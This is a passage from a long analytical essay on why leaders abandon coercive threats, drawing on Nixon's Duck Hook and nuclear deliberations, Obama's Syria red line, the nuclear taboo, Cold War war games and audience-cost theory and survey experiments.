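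A threatener promises to punish the other side if it refuses, so Hanoi's indifference does not by itself explain why Nixon cancelled the bombing. The rival claim is that this indifference, which Nixon had recognised by early October, had already given him enough reason to cancel. But Hanoi's indifference was a reason to cancel only if it also showed him that bombing would fail or take a long time to work.

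This makes the two explanations hard to separate. Three months of public support would have been enough if Nixon had expected Hanoi to give in after a week of bombing, and he could have fought a stubborn enemy if he had expected support to last for years. But he had reason to expect both a long campaign and an impatient public, and together these made the attack look bad. The demonstrations probably contributed to the cancellation in this way, but the documents do not show that they would have been enough without Hanoi's stubbornness.

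Opposition in the United States may also have contributed to that stubbornness. On 10 September Kissinger told Nixon that Hanoi was intransigent partly because it believed American opposition to the war was growing, and that it seemed prepared "to try to wait us out". He warned that troop withdrawals would become like "salted peanuts" to the public, who would want more with each one. According to Haldeman's record, Nixon told Republican leaders on 27 September that the organisers of the October protest were prolonging the war, because the only hope for negotiation was to convince Hanoi that the United States would stay with it.

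Nixon and Kissinger were guessing about Hanoi, and both had an interest in blaming the protesters. Hanoi's leaders did follow the protests. On 14 October they released a letter from the prime minister, Pham Van Dong, encouraging the demonstrators, and the White House hurriedly put Vice President Agnew on television to denounce it. But Ho Chi Minh had rejected the American terms in August, before the size of the Moratorium was clear, so the autumn protests can at most have confirmed a policy Hanoi had already chosen.

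The Defense Department historians note that after Nixon's speech of 3 November his approval rating rose to 68 per cent and the House of Representatives passed a resolution supporting him. If lack of support had been the main obstacle, he could then have revived the attack. He did not, perhaps because the public had supported a speech about gradual withdrawal and might not have supported a bombing campaign. The historians also mention that American casualties were falling in the autumn of 1969 and that an attack would have raised them.

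### Obama's red line in Syria

Obama's "red line" began as a deterrent threat. Asked about the Syrian government's chemical weapons at a press conference on 20 August 2012, Obama said that moving or using "a whole bunch" of them would be a red line and would "change my calculus". In June 2013 the White House announced that President Bashar al-Assad's forces had used chemical weapons on a small scale several times, and promised military support to the Syrian opposition in response. This support may count as a substitute for carrying out the threat, but Obama had not specified a punishment to compare it with.

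On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus. The American government counted 1,429 dead, while Britain and France could confirm only a few hundred. Obama prepared to fire cruise missiles at Syrian military targets, and Britain and France were expected to take part.

The British prime minister, David Cameron, recalled Parliament. His motion supported military action only in principle and promised a second vote before British forces took part, but the House of Commons defeated it on 29 August by 285 votes to 272. Cameron said at once that he would respect the result. A British prime minister can legally order an attack without Parliament's consent, so the vote blocked British participation only because Cameron chose to abide by it. The vote did not stop the United States, which could carry out the strike without British help and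 still had French support.

Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to strike, that he believed he could do so without Congress, and that he would ask for its approval anyway. Most of his advisers had expected him to go ahead. Jeffrey Goldberg reports in *The Obama Doctrine*, a 2016 *Atlantic* article based on interviews with Obama, that the national security adviser, Susan Rice, argued that holding back would do serious and lasting damage to American credibility. On 4 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the use of force by 10 votes to 7, but the House looked likely to refuse. Obama would not say what he would do if he lost. Striking after losing a vote he had asked for would have been far harder than striking without asking, so he had come close to giving Congress a veto he believed it did not have.

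Obama gave Goldberg several reasons for stopping. United Nations inspectors were still in Syria, Cameron had failed to win Parliament's consent, and Obama had long thought presidents should not stretch their power to make war. He also said that missiles could not destroy the chemical weapons, and that Assad might survive the strike and claim to have defied the United States. These last two reasons belong to the first explanation, that punishment would have achieved too little. He gave the interviews more than two years later, when he was defending one of the most criticised decisions of his presidency. But his request to Congress at the time is evidence that domestic support mattered to him, unless he wanted a way out and expected Congress to provide one.

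### Whether the Syrian threat was dropped

On 9 September a reporter in London asked the Secretary of State, John Kerry, whether Assad could do anything to avoid an attack. Kerry said Assad could hand over all his chemical weapons within a week, but was not about to do so. Later that day Russia, Assad's main ally, proposed almost the same thing, and Syria welcomed the idea. Obama and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, had already discussed the weapons at a summit a few days earlier. But Kerry's remark publicly attached a demand and a deadline to the American threat, which changed it from a punishment for Ghouta into something like an ultimatum.

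On 10 September Obama asked Congress to postpone its votes, and neither chamber ever voted. He kept American forces in position and said the offer had come partly because of the "credible threat" of military action. Four days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan for removing the weapons, and Syria joined the treaty that bans them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of these left the country in June 2014, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which supervised the work.

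Obama therefore dropped one threat and partly succeeded with another. He never punished Assad for Ghouta, but his threat to strike unless Assad gave up his chemical weapons was still pending when Assad agreed to do so, and it is hard to see why Syria would have made that offer that week without it. Assad told Russian television on 12 September that he was acting because Russia had asked him to, and that American threats had not influenced him. But he also said that Washington would have to stop threatening Syria before the agreement could be completed, which suggests that the threats were on his mind.

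This partial success is more surprising given the opposition in Congress, because anyone could see that Obama might lose the vote. Kerry had also promised that the strike would be "unbelievably small". The numerical game shows how a weak threat could still work if the demand was small enough. Suppose giving up the weapons lowered Assad's payoff by 2 instead of the original 8, and the small strike would have lowered it by 10 instead of 20. He would then do better to comply if he thought a strike was more than 20 per cent likely. The agreement also gave him some assurance, since the United States would need his government in place to hand over the weapons.

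The agreement succeeded only in part because Syria did not declare everything, and because the agreement could not remove chlorine, which has ordinary industrial uses. Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW found that government forces had dropped chlorine on towns in 2014 and 2015. They also held the government responsible for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, which killed more than 80 people. Three days after the attack, Trump ordered 59 cruise missiles fired at a Syrian airbase. In April 2018, chlorine killed 43 people at Douma, by the OPCW's later count, and the United States, Britain and France struck Syria together.

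Trump did not ask Congress to approve either strike, and the British prime minister, Theresa May, did not ask Parliament before joining the second. Legislators in both countries could obstruct a strike in 2013 mainly because Obama and Cameron had asked for their approval. It is also unclear whether a strike in 2013 would have prevented the later chemical attacks, since the one on Douma came only a year after Trump had punished an earlier attack.

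## Explanation three: moral revulsion and the rule against nuclear use

Obama threatened Syria to enforce a rule against a kind of weapon, and a similar rule may stop a leader from carrying out a threat. On this view, leaders withhold some punishments because they find them abhorrent or accept a rule against them, even when punishing might benefit them. A leader who only calculates would go ahead if the gain were large enough, and one held back by opponents would go ahead if those opponents gave in. A leader who thinks it is wrong to burn a city would refuse in both cases. The best-known example is nuclear weapons, which no government has used in war since 1945.

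Moral revulsion explains bluffs more easily than it explains sincere threats that are later dropped. A leader who could never order a nuclear attack presumably knows that when threatening one. For revulsion to make a leader drop a sincere threat, something has to change before the deadline. For example, staff might produce a target list with casualty estimates the leader had not imagined, or ministers and allies might be more horrified than expected.

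### How the nuclear taboo works

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the main statement of this view in *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999). By "taboo" she means the belief that using nuclear weapons first is wrong, rather than the record of non-use. Fear of nuclear retaliation can't explain why the United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, why Britain did not use them in the Falklands, or why states without them have attacked states that had them. Tannenwald suggests that these attackers may have expected the taboo to protect them. If so, the taboo also weakens nuclear compellence, because a target that trusts it will find a nuclear threat hard to believe.

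Personal conviction restrained some officials. Dean Rusk, Secretary of State under Kennedy and Johnson, wrote that he would never have taken part in ordering a nuclear first strike, except possibly to stop a massive Soviet attack on Western Europe. Robert McNamara, their Secretary of Defense, said he had privately advised both presidents never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they agreed. American policy at the time was to threaten first use, so if these recollections are right, part of the policy was a bluff.

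Leaders without such convictions may still fear condemnation. In 1953 Eisenhower called nuclear weapons "simply another weapon in our arsenal" and agreed with Dulles that "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons would have to be destroyed". Dulles conceded that the United States could not use an atomic bomb "in the present state of world opinion". They said this in private and resented the constraint, so they were probably not just trying to look virtuous. But in May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan to attack China with atomic weapons if the Korean talks collapsed. The talks produced an armistice, so we don't know whether the taboo would have stopped them.

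The taboo may also keep officials from considering an option at all. In 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to make faster progress in Vietnam. The last, which he called "virtually unthinkable", was to create a wasteland in southern North Vietnam with small nuclear weapons. The next year General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, set up a secret group to study nuclear options for defending the besieged base at Khe Sanh, but officials in Washington quickly shut it down because they feared a leak.

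In the Gulf War, President George H. W. Bush decided in December 1990 that he would not use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used chemical ones. American officials still made nuclear threats during the crisis, some of them vague, and any official who knew of Bush's decision when making such a threat was bluffing.

Tannenwald argues that the overall pattern of non-use makes no sense without the taboo, but she does not claim that the taboo accounts for most cases. Her theory predicts that the burden of proof will shift as the taboo grows. In 1945 the few officials with doubts about bombing Japan had to justify them, while by the 1960s anyone proposing nuclear use had to justify even raising the subject. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, she attributes the taboo's growth partly to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons.

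If only practical considerations mattered, the records should show officials discussing escalation, targets and the supply of bombs. If the taboo mattered too, as the theory holds, officials should also mention it as a drawback of nuclear use or say that such use was simply wrong. She finds a good deal of this "taboo talk", including complaints about the taboo from officials who wanted to use the weapons.

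### The case for prudence

Practical reasons could produce much of the same restraint. During the Korean War, the Joint Chiefs wanted to save a small stockpile for Europe and saw few good targets in Korea. They also feared that atomic bombs would frighten other enemies less if the bombs failed to be decisive there. In Vietnam, American leaders worried that nuclear use might bring China into the war. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, adds that other states might impose severe sanctions, and that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state might look like a sign of weakness.

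A purely selfish government could also want to preserve the rule. Tannenwald acknowledges that rationalist theories can easily explain a convention against using nuclear weapons, because the weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them. A leader might keep to the convention for fear of setting a precedent that an enemy would follow. But Tannenwald found little concern in the records of the 1950s about showing that the weapons were usable, so precedent is a weak explanation for that decade. By 1991 such long-term worries were the main practical constraint, and officials mixed them with talk of the taboo.

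She responds to the practical explanation by arguing that the taboo may have shaped the practical reasons. In Korea, officers tended to find suitable targets if they favoured nuclear use and none if they opposed it. American forces were also poorly prepared to use atomic weapons on the battlefield, partly because President Harry Truman had been reluctant to treat them as ordinary weapons. This argument is plausible, but it makes her theory harder to test. If a shortage of targets can result from the taboo, a record full of practical objections no longer counts against the theory. The influence could also run the other way, if officers who thought the bomb militarily wasteful cited world opinion to strengthen their case.

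Burr and Kimball use the word "taboo" to cover both moral and practical considerations, including the danger of escalation and the usefulness of the weapons. Their conclusion that taboo considerations discouraged Nixon from using nuclear weapons therefore does not mean that he or anyone else thought using them was wrong.

### Nixon's conversation with Kissinger on 25 April 1972

Nixon is a hard test for the taboo because, as Tannenwald says, he probably did not share it. He later wrote that before taking office he had considered bombing North Vietnam's dikes or using nuclear weapons, and had rejected both because the uproar would have damaged his foreign policy "on all fronts". Tannenwald presents the cancellation of Duck Hook as another case where public condemnation held him back, and places it after the mass protests of October 1969. Papers released later suggest he decided before the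 protests. Duck Hook was also mostly conventional, so a rule against nuclear weapons can't explain why he dropped the mining and bombing.

The spring of 1972 is a better test because North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, its army was overrunning parts of the South, and Nixon thought the stakes were enormous. In early April, he told Kissinger that if they lost, "the United States will never again have a foreign policy", according to the State Department's *Conversation Between President Nixon and the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*.

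On 25 April Kissinger was setting out ways to escalate the war when Nixon said, "I'd rather use the nuclear bomb." According to The Independent's *Nixon wanted to drop nuclear bomb on Vietnam*, Kissinger answered, "That, I think, would just be too much." Nixon replied, "The nuclear bomb. Does that bother you? I just want you to think big."

Nixon was comparing the bomb with an attack on the dikes, which he also strongly favoured. Burr and Kimball report that he assumed a nuclear attack on some other target would kill fewer civilians and still have a powerful psychological effect on Hanoi and Moscow. If he meant this, a rule against nuclear weapons would have favoured the option he expected to kill more civilians. Tannenwald recognises the general problem that a taboo on one weapon can draw attention away from the harm that other weapons do.

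It is not clear whether Nixon was serious. The Nixon Presidential Library and Museum's *Tape Subject Log* shows that Haldeman and press secretary Ronald Ziegler were also in the room. The log lists nuclear weapons in a single entry, after power plants, fuel dumps and docks and before South Vietnam's chances. In the same half-hour, the men discussed Kissinger's trip to Moscow and how the press was taking it. Nixon may have been provoking Kissinger or thinking aloud, and this was hardly a formal review of nuclear options. But he told *Time* magazine in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons to end the war. Kissinger publicly denied that the government had ever considered using them in a concrete crisis.

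Kissinger is the only person known to have objected during the conversation, and his reason for saying "too much" is unclear. He may have thought that the bomb was wrong, that it was out of proportion to the war, or that the reaction would be too damaging. His earlier writing doesn't settle the question, since he advocated tactical nuclear weapons for limited wars in a 1957 book and later retreated from the idea. Burr and Kimball say that other advisers and planners also had reservations, and that Nixon may privately have shared them, but they don't say what those reservations were. Laird recalled telling Kissinger to "just forget it", but the reason he gave was that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to Vietnam.

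Kissinger gave a practical reason for sparing civilians in a taped call in May, which Liberation News quotes. Nixon complained that Kissinger was too concerned about civilians killed by the bombing, and said he did not care about them. Kissinger answered, "I don't want the world to be mobilized against you as a butcher." Liberation News concludes that his concern was only political. That may be right, but an adviser who morally opposed killing civilians would also have had good reason to make this argument, because Nixon might listen to it even though he said he did not care about the deaths.

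In May 1972 Nixon mined the ports and began a large conventional bombing campaign. He also left Hanoi unsure whether he would use nuclear weapons. That December Le Duc Tho told Kissinger that his side sometimes thought the Americans would use them, but that the country had already taken the equivalent of 600 atomic bombs and would not submit. So the implied threat had some credibility but did not make Hanoi give way, perhaps because conventional bombing had already done so much damage.

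The conversation fits the weaker form of the taboo, in which a leader without scruples has to deal with other people's. Nixon expected the idea to bother Kissinger, and Kissinger dismissed it without giving a reason, as we would expect if anyone proposing nuclear use had to justify it. But Kissinger might have dismissed any wild suggestion just as briefly, and Nixon had a conventional attack available that he thought might work.

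### What officials did in war games

War games provide evidence about officials other than Nixon. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) studied declassified records of Cold War exercises in which senior American officials played out crises that could lead to nuclear war. The players decided not to launch nuclear attacks. According to Ludvik's (2019) review of the study, *Article Review 120*, it covers 26 games held between 1958 and 1972, against both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. The players debated their decisions afterwards, and Pauly sorted the reasons they gave.

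| Reason for not using nuclear weapons | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of retaliation | 12 |
| Lack of military usefulness | 9 |
| Damage to reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Setting a precedent | 1 |

A game can appear in more than one row. Ludvik later gives the number for ethics as two, but it is low either way. If most officials had believed nuclear use was wrong, they would probably have said so more often in long private discussions. Ludvik concludes that few policymakers shared the taboo. The table also has little evidence that officials feared setting a precedent, so prudence in these games mostly meant avoiding retaliation and preferring weapons that would work better.

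The figures do less to weaken Tannenwald's weaker claim. Players who worried about their country's reputation must have expected others to condemn nuclear use, and she counts fear of condemnation as one way the taboo works. Fear of retaliation, the most common reason, is also of limited relevance to threats against a country like North Vietnam, which could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

Ludvik thinks about a quarter of the classifications are debatable. In one 1972 game, for example, players saw no real role for nuclear weapons and also doubted that they could avoid escalation, but Pauly recorded only the fear of retaliation. The available scenario descriptions are also very brief. One is just "Poland crisis". If that crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, which the West did not resist militarily, there was no restraint to explain.

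Players also knew that nobody would die. That might have made them more willing to use nuclear weapons, which would make their caution more impressive. Students who played similar games at Stanford University in the 1960s were less cautious than the officials. This is a reason not to assume that ordinary people's answers show how leaders would behave. (A later section considers how language models behave in simulated crises.)

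### Telling moral motives from practical ones

A record without moral language could come from people who had no scruples or from people who took their scruples for granted. Tannenwald argues that a taboo at its strongest may become an assumption that nobody needs to state. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), which examines games played at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, points out that many of the researchers there had fled or lived through the Second World War and did not think about nuclear war casually. Their experience makes unspoken scruples plausible, but if both moral talk and silence count as evidence for a taboo, no record could be evidence against one.

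A better test is to remove the practical objections and see whether people still refuse. Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at RAND, came close to this in 1965, when he described hypothetical weapons to State Department planners. In one design, a nuclear explosion over the battlefield would drive metal projectiles at the target, which would suffer only conventional damage. In another, the explosion would occur in the United States. The planners opposed them all. Cohen concluded that the damage was irrelevant to them, and that setting off any nuclear explosive in anger was "a political taboo".

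Cohen's story is good evidence that the planners objected to more than the destruction. But he was an enthusiast recalling a failed pitch, and the planners may have feared that any nuclear explosion in war would make the next one easier.

The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino used a similar idea in a survey that War on the Rocks describes. They asked Americans to imagine that Iran had started a war and killed more than 10,000 American service members, and that an invasion would probably kill another 20,000. The alternatives included a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill 100,000 civilians and a conventional attack that would kill the same number. Because the death tolls are equal, anyone who preferred the conventional attack would have to object to something about nuclear weapons themselves, although the objection could be fear of setting a precedent rather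 than moral revulsion. Ludvik counts the survey among growing evidence that the moral inhibition is weaker than Tannenwald believes.

The clearest evidence of a moral motive would be a leader refusing to order a nuclear attack despite believing it would succeed without escalation, condemnation or a dangerous precedent. Tannenwald sees little reason to think Nixon would have held back in Vietnam if he could have used small nuclear weapons in secret, as he did with the bombing of Cambodia. But nobody could have hidden a nuclear explosion, so he never faced that choice. Historians can look instead for discussions in which someone answered an adviser's practical objections, to see whether the adviser then agreed or raised new ones. The known exchange of 25 April is too short for that. Nixon asked Kissinger whether the bomb bothered him, but told him to think big before Kissinger could answer.

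## What it costs a leader to back down

A leader who sees no point in a punishment, or who faces opposition to it, may still inflict it if backing down would hurt more. Even a leader who finds the punishment abhorrent might carry it out under enough pressure. The three explanations therefore work best when backing down does a leader fairly little harm. Many political scientists have argued that it does a lot of harm, at least after a public threat, because voters punish leaders who do not keep their word. In the numerical game, this penalty was one source of *b*, the loss from backing down, and a large enough *b* made the threat believable. Other governments may also think less of a leader who backs down, but that is a separate loss with its own evidence.

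### How a public threat could commit a leader

A leader who backs down in a crisis gives up whatever is in dispute, and that loss is the same on the first day as on the last. Backing down can also bring audience costs, but only if the leader first took a public stand. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at every moment. In this model, the audience costs of backing down grow as the public confrontation goes on.

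Suppose two leaders would each lose 6 by going to war. Leader A's audience cost starts at zero and rises by 2 a week, while leader B's rises by 1 a week. After three weeks, A would lose as much by backing down as by fighting, and from then on A prefers to fight. At that point B would lose only 3 by backing down, so B does better to back down than to fight. If both hold out beyond the sixth week, neither has a reason to back down, and they go to war.

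B might hold out past the third week because B doesn't know how much A dreads war. If A would lose 12 by fighting, A is not committed until the sixth week and may still quit before then. But A would lose more by retreating with each week that passes, so a leader who dreads war has good reason to quit early or avoid the confrontation. The longer A stays in, the more likely A is to fight. The crisis can reveal a determination that A had from the start, but it can also create one, since a leader who would have conceded on the first day may prefer war by the fourth week.

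Fearon concluded that once a crisis has begun, publicly known differences in military strength and interests have no direct effect on who backs down, because both sides took them into account before it started. He also concluded that the side with greater audience costs is less likely to back down. He expected democracies to generate these costs more easily, so their leaders should back down less often and signal their intentions more credibly.

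The argument requires five premises, which Slantchev lists in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*. Backing down must carry a penalty for the leader beyond losing the stakes, this penalty must grow as the crisis escalates, and it must be able to exceed the loss from war. The leader must also have no other means of coercion, and the attempt to coerce must not make it harder for the opponent to concede. Slantchev doubts that the penalty often exceeds the loss from war. The last premise fails in one of Fearon's own examples, because British troop movements in 1755 made it harder for both the French and the British to back down. A public ultimatum may likewise make it harder for the target to comply as well as for the threatener to retreat. Fearon's claim about democracies is not part of the model, and he called it a "plausible working hypothesis".

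### What people say in surveys

Audience costs are hard to measure by looking at what happens to leaders who back down, because leaders choose when to threaten and when to retreat. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. Tomz randomly assigned respondents to read about a president who stayed out of a foreign crisis or one who threatened force and then did nothing. Respondents thought less of the second president under a wide range of conditions. When asked why, they tended to mention inconsistency, damaged credibility and incompetence, according to Snyder and Borghard.

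Tomz's comparison shows that an empty threat is less popular than no threat. It doesn't show what a president should do after making a threat, because that depends on how voters would react to going to war. Trager and Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, ran two experiments to find out. In each, respondents read that a foreign government had massed troops on the border of a smaller neighbour, then each saw only one version of what followed.

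The first experiment, on 10,400 Americans in the autumn of 2006, varied what the president said. When the president stayed out and one country overran its smaller neighbour, 40 per cent approved. When the president said the United States "will not tolerate" an invasion and then did nothing, 25 per cent approved. When the president promised that the American military would protect the smaller country and then did nothing, 16 per cent approved. Failing to act on a specific threat lowered approval by 24 points, and failing to act on a vague one lowered it by about 15.

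The second experiment, conducted with 2,500 people in October 2008, used the specific threat and added two war scenarios. In both scenarios, more than 4,000 American troops died in a year of fighting.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Stayed out from the start | 35% |
| Threatened, then backed down | 24% |
| Threatened, fought and failed to drive out the invader | 40% |
| Threatened, fought and drove out the invader | 55% |

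Approval was highest when the threat worked and the foreign government withdrew. But once the threat had failed, respondents preferred a president who lost 4,000 lives for nothing to one who backed down, by 16 points, which is too large a gap to be sampling error. If voters behave like this, a president could make a threat believable just by wording it precisely, and would then have a political reason to fight even a hopeless war.

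Trager and Vavreck point out that people may hope on the eve of a war that the president will not start it, and still think less of a president who makes a threat and backs down than of one who makes a threat and fights.

The penalty for backing down from the same specific threat, though, was 24 points in the first experiment and 11 in the second, apparently because small differences in the story changed the answers. After a failed war, 53 per cent of people disapproved of a Republican president but only 34 per cent disapproved of a Democrat, perhaps because voters suspect Republicans of being too eager to fight. Trager and Vavreck found no such difference in the penalty for backing down. A Republican like Nixon would therefore have gained less by fighting on after a failed threat than the average figures suggest.

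Some excuses shrink the penalty for backing down. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz described to respondents a president who backed down and said new information had made this the prudent choice. Snyder and Borghard, who discuss an early version of the study, report that audience costs then "shrink dramatically". In Trager and Vavreck's study, the president instead said that using force was not in the country's interests at that time and promised to apply diplomatic pressure, which did not reduce the penalty. New information suggests that the threat was reasonable when made, but the president could have known the country's interests before making it. Donald Trump's reports of progress in the talks with Iran were closer to the new-information excuse.

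It is also unclear what respondents were punishing. A president who backs down has both made a threat and broken it, while one who stays out has done neither, so low approval could be a reaction to either act. The course notes *Audience costs (Week 7)* credit this criticism to the political scientists Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger, who argued in 2016 that earlier experiments had combined the two effects in one comparison. Dislike of threats can't fully explain the low approval, because approval in the second experiment was highest when a threat succeeded, but some people may resent a threat only when it fails.

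All the threats in Trager and Vavreck's stories were deterrent, with the president warning a government not to invade and the government invading anyway. When a compellent threat such as an ultimatum fails, the target usually carries on as before, and voters see no new outrage to remind them of the president's promise. The penalty for dropping an ultimatum might therefore be smaller, although these experiments did not test that.

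### What happened to leaders who backed down

Snyder and Borghard think surveys exaggerate the penalty for backing down, because respondents see the president's words beside the president's actions and are asked for a rating, while real voters hear about a threat among other news. They searched the crises since 1945 for evidence that real publics had punished leaders for backing down, concentrating on the cases where such evidence should have been easiest to find. They found no case in which a public opposed force before the threat and then punished its leader for not using it, which would have been the most convincing evidence.

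The Suez crisis of 1956 comes closest to a fair test because the ultimatum was clear. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had nationalised the Suez Canal in July. At the end of October, Israel invaded Egypt by secret arrangement with Britain and France, which then gave Israel and Egypt 12 hours to withdraw ten miles from the canal and demanded that Egypt admit British and French troops. Egypt refused. British and French aircraft bombed Egyptian airfields, and a small force landed at the northern end of the canal. Then the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars, and on 6 November the British and French stopped and began to withdraw.

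British voters did not seem to mind. In September, 49 per cent had opposed giving Egypt an ultimatum and 34 per cent had supported it. A few days after the ceasefire, 53 per cent agreed with the way the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January because of ill health, but the Conservatives increased their majority at the next election. In France, satisfaction with the prime minister, Guy Mollet, rose from 29 per cent in July 1956 to 39 per cent the following March. Critics in Britain attacked the decision to use force and Eden's lies about Israel, and hardly mentioned the difference between the ultimatum and what followed.

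Suez is an imperfect example of backing down, because Britain and France did attack. Snyder and Borghard reply that nobody in Britain claimed the operation had fulfilled the threat. But Eden also had an unusually good excuse, because everyone could see that the United States, Britain's most powerful ally, had forced him to stop.

Voters seem to have punished Jimmy Carter for being weak while Iran held Americans hostage, and might have done so just as severely if he had threatened nothing. In April 1980 he said that if new sanctions failed, the only next step he could see was "some sort of military action". A rescue mission failed a week later, and no other military action followed. By June, 74 per cent of Americans rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But the public had turned against him before he made the threat. In January, 58 per cent already wanted stronger action, and in early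 April, 77 per cent thought it had been a big mistake not to give Iran an ultimatum within 72 hours.

John F. Kennedy's discussions during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 are better evidence that leaders fear the penalty for backing down. In September he had warned Moscow against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. When he learned in October that the missiles were there, he told his advisers, almost joking, that he should have said the month before that he didn't care. Since he had said he would not accept them, he thought doing nothing would increase the risks. A week later his brother Robert told him he would have been impeached if he had not acted, and Kennedy agreed. But most Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before he said anything about missiles. Snyder and Borghard conclude that the public was already hawkish and that audience costs were at most an added complication.

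"The Cost of Empty Threats: A Penny, Not a Pound" gives four reasons why audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home for backing down from a threat, rarely affect a crisis. Leaders avoid threats that would commit them. Voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier statement. They also care about national honour whether or not the leader has made a threat. Threatened authoritarian governments don't think about a democratic leader's audience as the theory requires. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, for example, wanted the deal over Cuba to include the removal of American missiles from Turkey. According to one of his assistants, it never occurred to anyone in Moscow that saying so in public would make things harder for Kennedy.

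During the Iran hostage crisis, Carter warned Tehran, partly in private, of extremely grave consequences if it harmed the hostages or put them on trial, and Iranian leaders appear to have taken this seriously. But his public threats failed to make them release the hostages. Carter faced the same voters both times, so a difference in audience costs is unlikely to explain why one threat worked and the other did not. Iran would have given up much more by releasing the hostages than by sparing them a trial.

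The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions from studying a dozen crises. *Audience costs (Week 7)* records that he chose crises "involving great powers, at least one of which was a democracy", that ended without war. He argued that democratic leaders do not deliberately create audience costs, that their opponents ignore such costs when they arise, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

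Slantchev accepts much of the first claim but thinks it supports the theory's main point, because leaders who avoid clear public threats to keep their freedom must believe that breaking one would hurt them. He finds the evidence for the second claim weak. In the Moroccan crisis of 1911, for instance, Trachtenberg offered nothing to show that Britain's public threats had failed to influence Germany. Some of Trachtenberg's evidence even supports the theory. The German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling in that crisis, and his government suffered badly when it accepted what Germans saw as a humiliation.

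The two sides of this debate also disagree about the 1962 war between India and China. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, kept a border dispute with China secret until 1959, when his government published the diplomatic letters. Slantchev argues that the opposition forced him to publish, that the public outcry made concessions impossible, and that China attacked because it saw he was committed. Snyder and Borghard argue that Nehru had always wanted to take a hard line. In late 1960, when public interest in the border had died down, he ordered the troop deployments that most alarmed China. Indians opposed concessions because they regarded China as an aggressor and expected to win.

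Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an audience cost. Slantchev suggests that a leader who argues publicly for a firm stand may persuade voters that firmness is right. If he then retreats, they punish him for choosing a policy they now think is bad, and his inconsistency hardly matters. Snyder and Borghard would not call this an audience cost, because the voters are judging policy. Under either definition, voters punish the leader more for retreating than they would have if he had kept quiet. This kind of persuasion is also the only mechanism Slantchev knows of that would make the cost grow during a crisis, as Fearon's model requires.

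Statistical studies have not settled the matter. Trager and Vavreck discuss research by Giacomo Chiozza and Hein Goemans, who found in 2004 that democratic leaders who lost a war left office no sooner than those who won one or stayed out of a crisis. If defeat does not shorten a leader's career, a dropped threat probably won't either. But leaders may fight only when they could lose and still keep office, in which case these findings are little evidence of what would happen to other leaders.

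Fearon's expectation that democratic threats work better has not held up well. Early studies seemed to confirm it, but Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed that the standard databases consisted largely of disputes in which nobody had made a relevant threat. In 2012 they repeated the test with Sechser's collection of compellent threats and found that threats by democracies were no more successful than threats by other governments. This makes it hard to believe that elections give a government much extra power to coerce. The result is still consistent with the idea that an audience can commit a leader, because an autocrat may have one too, in the army or the ruling party.

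### Why the surveys and the histories can both be right

The surveys measure what would happen to a president who made a clear threat and dropped it. The histories cover only leaders who chose to take that risk, and those leaders are unlikely to be typical. Suppose 100 leaders are considering an ultimatum, and 50 of them would lose 24 points of approval by backing down, while the other 50 would lose 4. In the first group, only 10 make the threat and 1 of them retreats. In the second group, 30 make it and 15 retreat. Historians can study only those 16 retreats, in which the average loss is about 5 points. If all 100 leaders had made the threat and backed down, the average loss would have been 14.

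In Trager and Vavreck's first experiment, backing down from a vague threat hurt a leader less than backing down from a specific one. Real threats are often vaguer than either of theirs, which suggests that real leaders lose less than the experiment implies. Leaders tend to warn of "grave consequences" without saying what they will do or when. Barack Obama did not say how he would punish Syria for crossing his "red line", so voters could not easily tell whether he had followed through.

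Leaders may have reason to keep a threat vague even if they don't fear their voters. Snyder and Borghard argue that leaders in a crisis are still finding out how determined the other side is, and one who commits too early may have to fight an unnecessary war. Secret threats could help tell these motives apart. If leaders are vague mainly because of voters, they should be more precise when voters can't hear. Nixon's ultimatum to Hanoi was private, yet it left the punishment vague. He seems to have wanted room for manoeuvre for reasons largely unrelated to voters, although he might also have worried about a leak.

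Secrecy also kept Nixon's domestic audience costs close to zero, because Americans could not punish him for dropping an ultimatum they had not heard about. If he had announced the deadline on television in July, he might have found it harder to cancel the attack. Or he might have faced the same objections in October, canceled anyway, and told the public that fighting in the South had slackened. The experiments suggest that such an excuse could have worked.

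Trump's threats against Iran in 2026 were about as public and specific as threats can be, and he still dropped them repeatedly. He presumably did not expect backing down to hurt him much. Even if he lost support afterwards, voters could have been reacting to the war, its economic effects or something unrelated to Iran. To identify an audience cost, researchers would need to show that voters liked him less than they would have if he had fought the same war without making any threats.

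A leader may also accept a large penalty for backing down if retreat brings enough in return. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) models disputes between countries as a series and estimates audience costs from how governments behave over time. In that model, a government accepts a large penalty only if it expects the resulting peace to last.

### Reputation with other governments

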